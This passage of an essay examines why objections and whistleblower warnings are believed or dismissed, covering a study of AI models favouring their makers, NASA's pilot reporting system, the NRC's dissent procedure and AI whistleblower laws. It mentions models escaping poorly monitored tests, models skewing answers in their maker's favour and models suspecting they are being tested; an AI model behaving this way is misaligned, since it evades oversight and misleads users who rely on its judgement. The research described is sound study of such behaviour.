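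Suppose the same observer gives the forecast of catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks an incident like this one had an 80% chance of happening by now if the forecast is right. But complicated software often has security failures, so she puts the chance at 40% even if the forecast is wrong. The incident should then raise her estimate only from 10% to 18%.

She has good reason to take the second figure seriously, since it has nearly doubled. But people can reasonably doubt the forecast even after the attack, while anyone who still insists that the tests were well monitored needs to explain how the models got out. Predictions about OpenAI's conduct should also be judged separately from claims about what it has already done. Balesni was wrong to fear that the company would break with METR, but that doesn't show whether it fired him for a good reason.

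### Asking an AI model about its maker

Even people with access to inside records can have trouble analysing them. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones. Members of the public also ask AI models whether a story about a company is credible, which could create a new difficulty for objectors if a model tends to favour the company that made it.

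In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested this with 21 models from seven companies. They collected 206 negative news stories about those companies, mostly from the New York Times and the website Hacker News, and wrote 25 kinds of request. In some, they asked a model whether an article was correct, and in others, what it implied about the company or its chief executive. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its language, content and completeness, without being told which model had written it. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the answers.

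A company's models might give mild answers about its scandals because those scandals are mild. The researchers therefore compared each company's models with everyone else's. Suppose answers are scored from 0 (entirely unfavourable) to 1 (entirely favourable). A company's models average 0.50 on stories about their maker and 0.40 on stories about other companies, a difference of 0.10. Other companies' models also score 0.02 higher on that company's stories than on the rest. Subtracting this leaves 0.08, which is the models' bias towards their maker.

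| Maker | Estimated partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers by more than chance could plausibly explain. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear effect. On the original scale of 1 to 5, the effect was about 0.6 of a point for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would be very unlikely to notice a difference of 0.14 in a single conversation, and would need many answers from several companies' models to detect it.

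In one example, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. When they asked how they should change their dealings with Anthropic, Claude advised them not to change anything significant. That may be sensible advice about one late reply, so the comparison across hundreds of stories is more informative than any single answer.

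The experiment can't show why the models behave this way. A company might train a model to protect the company's reputation on purpose, or by accident, for instance by training it on employees' writing. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might develop the tendency by itself. They note that under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should be even-handed on political subjects but also cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation.

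At all four companies with a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. This could mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models mentioned a possible test of whether the model would accept invented documents about Anthropic. The stories in question broke after the models' training data ended. Such suspicion is a reasonable defence against forgery, but it would also work against an employee whose warning is true and too recent to be in the training data.

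## Do disclosure rules and reporting channels make objections credible?

Reformers have proposed ways to give objectors the evidence and security they may lack. Notices and change logs show when a change was made, and shared incident records gather other people's reports of it. Independent testing produces a measurement that doesn't depend on the objector's reputation. Protected channels make it safer to speak, but none of these reforms obliges anyone to act on a warning.

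### Change logs and outside tests

A change log can help users even when the maker doesn't know what has gone wrong. In March 2026 nobody at Anthropic knew that an update contained a bug that made Claude Code lose its own reasoning. A log could still have listed the update and its date, and users could then have compared the program before and after.

Outsiders need dates for changes to a company's promises too. Since 2024, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks describing how they will control their models' most serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly saying why. Stelling and colleagues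 point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. The scores measure only what companies wrote, and low marks are partly to be expected in such a young field.

Independent tests helped the West Virginia engineers because anyone could hire a Volkswagen, whereas an AI company can refuse outsiders access to its models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found that companies' terms of service often forbid outside safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal "safe harbour" like the one that protects people who test computer security. But access isn't enough if the company controls what testers may publish, and none of the twelve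 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

### NASA's reports from pilots

American aviation began pooling reports of near misses after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood when they could descend, and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

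The FAA wanted pilots to report safety incidents, but they were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident on a form that includes a name and contact details.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may telephone the person for more information.
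3. NASA sends back the part of the form that identifies the person and removes other identifying details from the report.
4. It puts reports in a public database and alerts the FAA and others to hazards that look urgent.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person filed a report within ten days. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, and they probably disclose many incidents that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

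NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year. This shows that people will use a channel they trust, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying on American airlines has become much safer since 1976, but airlines have also gained better training and instruments that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. The database also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

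Pilots trust NASA's aviation safety reporting system partly because NASA isn't a regulator and can't punish anyone, but this also means it can't order a repair. In November 2018, weeks after the Lion Air crash, an airline captain used the system to complain that the Boeing 737 MAX's manual was badly inadequate. Journalists found the complaint in the database the following March, after a second MAX crashed.

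### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

NASA's system collects reports and passes them on. When staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) think the agency has taken a wrong position, for example on the safety of a reactor, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion, which starts a procedure that ends in a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends this procedure as a model for any future government project to build AI as capable as people. Under the rules NRC (2023) issued, a Differing Professional Opinion went through the following stages.

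1. The employee normally discussed the matter with managers first. If that failed, she filed a form setting out the NRC's position, her objection, and the likely consequences of ignoring it. She could also suggest people to review it.
2. A programme manager checked within about ten business days whether the case qualified, and might try to settle it at a meeting.
3. Otherwise the NRC set up a panel, normally of three people. One came from her list if she had given one, and none was supposed to have authority over her. The panel agreed a written summary of the issues with her before investigating.
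4. The panel reported to a senior official, who made the decision and had to explain it but did not have to follow the panel's advice. The NRC aimed to finish within 135 business days, or about six months.
5. If she disagreed, she could appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners themselves if the office concerned reported to them. The official who had ruled against her submitted a statement of views. The target for an appeal was another 77 business days. Contractors could file an opinion but could not appeal.

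The NRC told panels to disregard the employee's qualifications and possible motives. Few organisations put such a rule in writing, and the physicists sorted papers in nearly the opposite way. An employee who wanted to hide her identity could also ask a manager to submit the case and relay messages, though the NRC didn't guarantee her anonymity.

However, the whole process takes place inside the agency. Panel members are normally NRC staff, and an appeal goes to someone higher in the same organisation. The rules preserve an employee's separate right to go to the agency's inspector general or to Congress.

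### Fear of reprisal at the NRC

The NRC has known for decades that its staff fear using the procedure. According to an audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, internal reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that people feared reprisals. A review panel, whose findings were presented in NRC (2002), wanted the agency to add an appeal stage and take steps to reduce this fear. The agency added the appeal, but the fear remained. In a 2015 survey, 68% of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who met a negative reaction after dissenting. These figures come from *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC.

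The figures for people who had used the procedure are worse, but hard to interpret. Utility Dive reports that in a 2016 survey, every response from these people said they felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists concedes that a single respondent could have produced this result, although its author had heard privately from more than one person with such complaints. The group also says in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern this way. Fear may explain part of that, but many may simply prefer an informal conversation, which the NRC tells people to try first.

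The NRC has little evidence about whether the procedure leads to better decisions. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, gathered more than 400 concerns about this procedure and a related one for objecting to draft documents. The agency's tracking records confirmed that cases took too long, but had no data for testing the other concerns. Harrison adds that the number of cases doesn't measure success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. If only a few people object in a year, the agency may be settling disagreements well or frightening its staff out of objecting. Managers told Harrison that they would keep the procedures even if no case ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal answer.

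By April 2019 the NRC was planning a way for staff to allege retaliation, and the 2023 rules refer to one. But Hastings-Woodhouse reports that the federal office that protects whistleblowers calls it "untested" whether the law protects people who use such channels.

### Quicker answers in 2026

The NRC overhauled both procedures in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress had told it to make delays proportionate to an objection's importance to safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended something similar. The two procedures handle at most about ten cases a year, but Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that some cases had slowed decisions badly and that many were "not all that safety significant". The agency cut the target time for a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 business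 days to between 11 and 21. Staff now rank each objection by safety importance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on nothing else until they finish.

A quick answer is valuable to an objector because a correct warning can prevent an accident only if people act on it in time. In two trials, the NRC answered objections to draft documents in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 days previously. The trials did not cover the longer procedure, so they provide little evidence about it.

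The NRC's ranking requires staff to judge how important an objection is before they have fully investigated it. Boeing's employees, for example, would probably have ranked the repeated activation of MCAS near the bottom in June 2016. The NRC will learn which important objections were ranked too low only by investigating some of the low-ranked ones.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Employees who get nowhere inside an organisation sometimes take their warnings outside it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happened to 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American campaign group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, using interviews and press reports.

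Organisations retaliated against 17 of the 30 people who made reports, and the evidence was unclear for three more, so the rate was 57 to 67%. Between 20 and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Only four (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it.

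Some of the shift from internal channels to outsiders comes from how the cases were chosen, so it doesn't by itself show that people go public because internal channels fail. If an employee warns her manager and the manager fixes the problem, she doesn't become a notable whistleblower. However, Beri and Baker cite other research that found the same shift. They think their figure for anonymity is too low, since someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous.

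The sample contains only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, so it can't show how often warnings are right. Suppose that 1,000 employees give warnings, 300 of them are right, and 30 of those become famous after the public learns the truth. Researchers who studied only those 30 would find that every warning was right and that somebody eventually listened, even though 700 of the warnings were wrong and 270 of the correct ones never became known. They would find the same if 900 of the warnings had been right.

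The retaliation figure could be too high because journalists like stories about persecuted employees, or too low because early retaliation may keep some objectors from ever becoming known. Even if the sample were unbiased, 17 cases out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 73%.

The study is more useful for showing that people with a grudge can still report real wrongdoing. At least a third of these whistleblowers seem to have acted partly out of a grudge, yet the wrongdoing they exposed was real. This gives some support to the NRC's rule that panels should ignore motives.

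### Who the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law. Bommasani and colleagues warned in June 2025 that this leaves a gap, because an AI company could do something dangerous without breaking the law. Their example was releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly closes the gap. It has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most powerful models. Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

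| Law | Who is protected | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
| AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
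| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology |

SB 53 sets a high bar for dangers that break no law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists. But to be protected, someone who thought her company was watching its tests too loosely, as two OpenAI employees did in 2026, would have to connect that worry with a disaster on this scale or with a breach of SB 53. She would also have to tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over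 her or the issue, since SB 53 doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

These provisions also don't protect an engineer who notices a danger outside her own job. California's general whistleblower law covers her, but, broadly speaking, only if she suspects a breach of law. So the law gives the least help to an employee whose colleagues may already tend to ignore her, if the deaf effect applies.

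SB 53 now provides a better answer to Bommasani and colleagues' example. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. An employee whose company ignores its framework can therefore report a breach of the law. But it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, which leaves employees with less to report.

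The European rules cover more people and allow a whistleblower to go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time. They apply only to breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous decision is more likely to count as a breach. Anyone may also complain to a national regulator about a breach of the Act. The Directive would probably be little help to an employee in San Francisco, where many of the leading companies are based.

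The American bill would fill more of the gap, since it covers failing to respond to a danger even if no other law forbids that failure. But Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a "substantial and specific danger" is hard to prove when experts disagree so widely about AI risk. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. That would protect more people who warn of an uncertain danger, whether they turn out to be right or wrong.

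SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, her employer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. In disputes such as the one over the researchers OpenAI dismissed, the company usually holds the records that could show this.

### What it costs to listen

Making it easier to complain also brings in more weak complaints. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. The SEC pays only when a case ends in a large penalty, often years after the tip, so the number of awards doesn't show how many tips were true. Someone still has to read the tips, and by one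 estimate the whistleblower programme has 30 to 50 employees. With 40, each would have to deal with about 625 tips a year, or two to three every working day.

Beri and Baker don't think rewarding false tips is a serious danger if investigators can recognise which tips are false. Punishing a company over a false tip does more harm, because a company that expects to be fined whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. Beri and Baker therefore want any office for AI whistleblowers to have enough staff.

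Reports can also expose trade secrets or show an attacker how to break into a system. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing the general nature of a risk, but telling the people who can fix a specific flaw about it before publishing the details. A company can give sensitive commercial information to a government that keeps it secure. Both methods rely on the people who first learn of a flaw to act on it.

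Some channels collect complaints that no one acts on. The Project On Government Oversight (2020), a campaign group that reviewed dissent channels at six federal agencies, found that many employees considered them a waste of time and feared retaliation. A channel can even delay a warning. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, staff could discuss an open case with colleagues, but the NRC restricted access to the documents until the case closed. This let the panel work without outside pressure, but it could also keep a sound objection from the public for months.

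Organizations can also publish information instead of making a real change, which critics call "transparency washing". Bommasani and colleagues answer that journalists, researchers and regulators can use the information to press for change, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use it.

### What the six explanations predict

If most objections are mistaken, channels that make objecting easier should receive mostly weak ones. The SEC's figures and King's remark about the NRC's cases are consistent with this. But neither organisation has reported checking a random sample of the objections it set aside, so the share of those that were sound is unknown.

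If objectors mainly lack proof, disputes should end quickly once they get dates, documents and one another's reports. This prediction has more evidence than the other five. The Therac-25 users' meeting of March 1987 and Anthropic's quick reversal over Claude Fable 5 both fit it, though openness may not fully explain either case.

If people judge objections by the standing of whoever makes them, they should be more likely to believe an objection when they don't know who made it. NASA and the NRC both offer ways to hide the objector's name, but there is no good evidence that this makes anyone more likely to believe the report. The NRC could compare signed objections with those submitted through a manager, but with ten or fewer cases a year, it would take a long time to collect enough to tell.

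If groups silence dissenters, we would expect people to speak up more after seeing others do so safely. Harrison reports that staff survey results at the Food and Drug Administration improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible. That is encouraging, though other changes at the agency could also have improved the results.

The NRC's history fits the view that organisations can't hear bad news. It revised its procedure for handling objections several times between 1987 and 2015, yet many of its staff were still afraid to object. If this view is right, reporting channels should work better when someone outside the objector's chain of command has to answer the objection. The NRC tried to arrange this for its panels but can't show whether it helped.

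If companies discredit objectors on purpose, we would expect them to comply formally with disclosure rules while revealing as little as possible, and to change course only when somebody can penalise them. Volkswagen behaved this way until regulators threatened to keep its 2016 models off the market. The vague wording of AI companies' safety frameworks is also consistent with this explanation, but an honest company might write "as appropriate" simply because it didn't know what its next model could do.

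From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports that AI companies' employees make under SB 53. A low number of reports could mean that the companies are behaving well, that employees are afraid to report, or that few employees have jobs the law covers.
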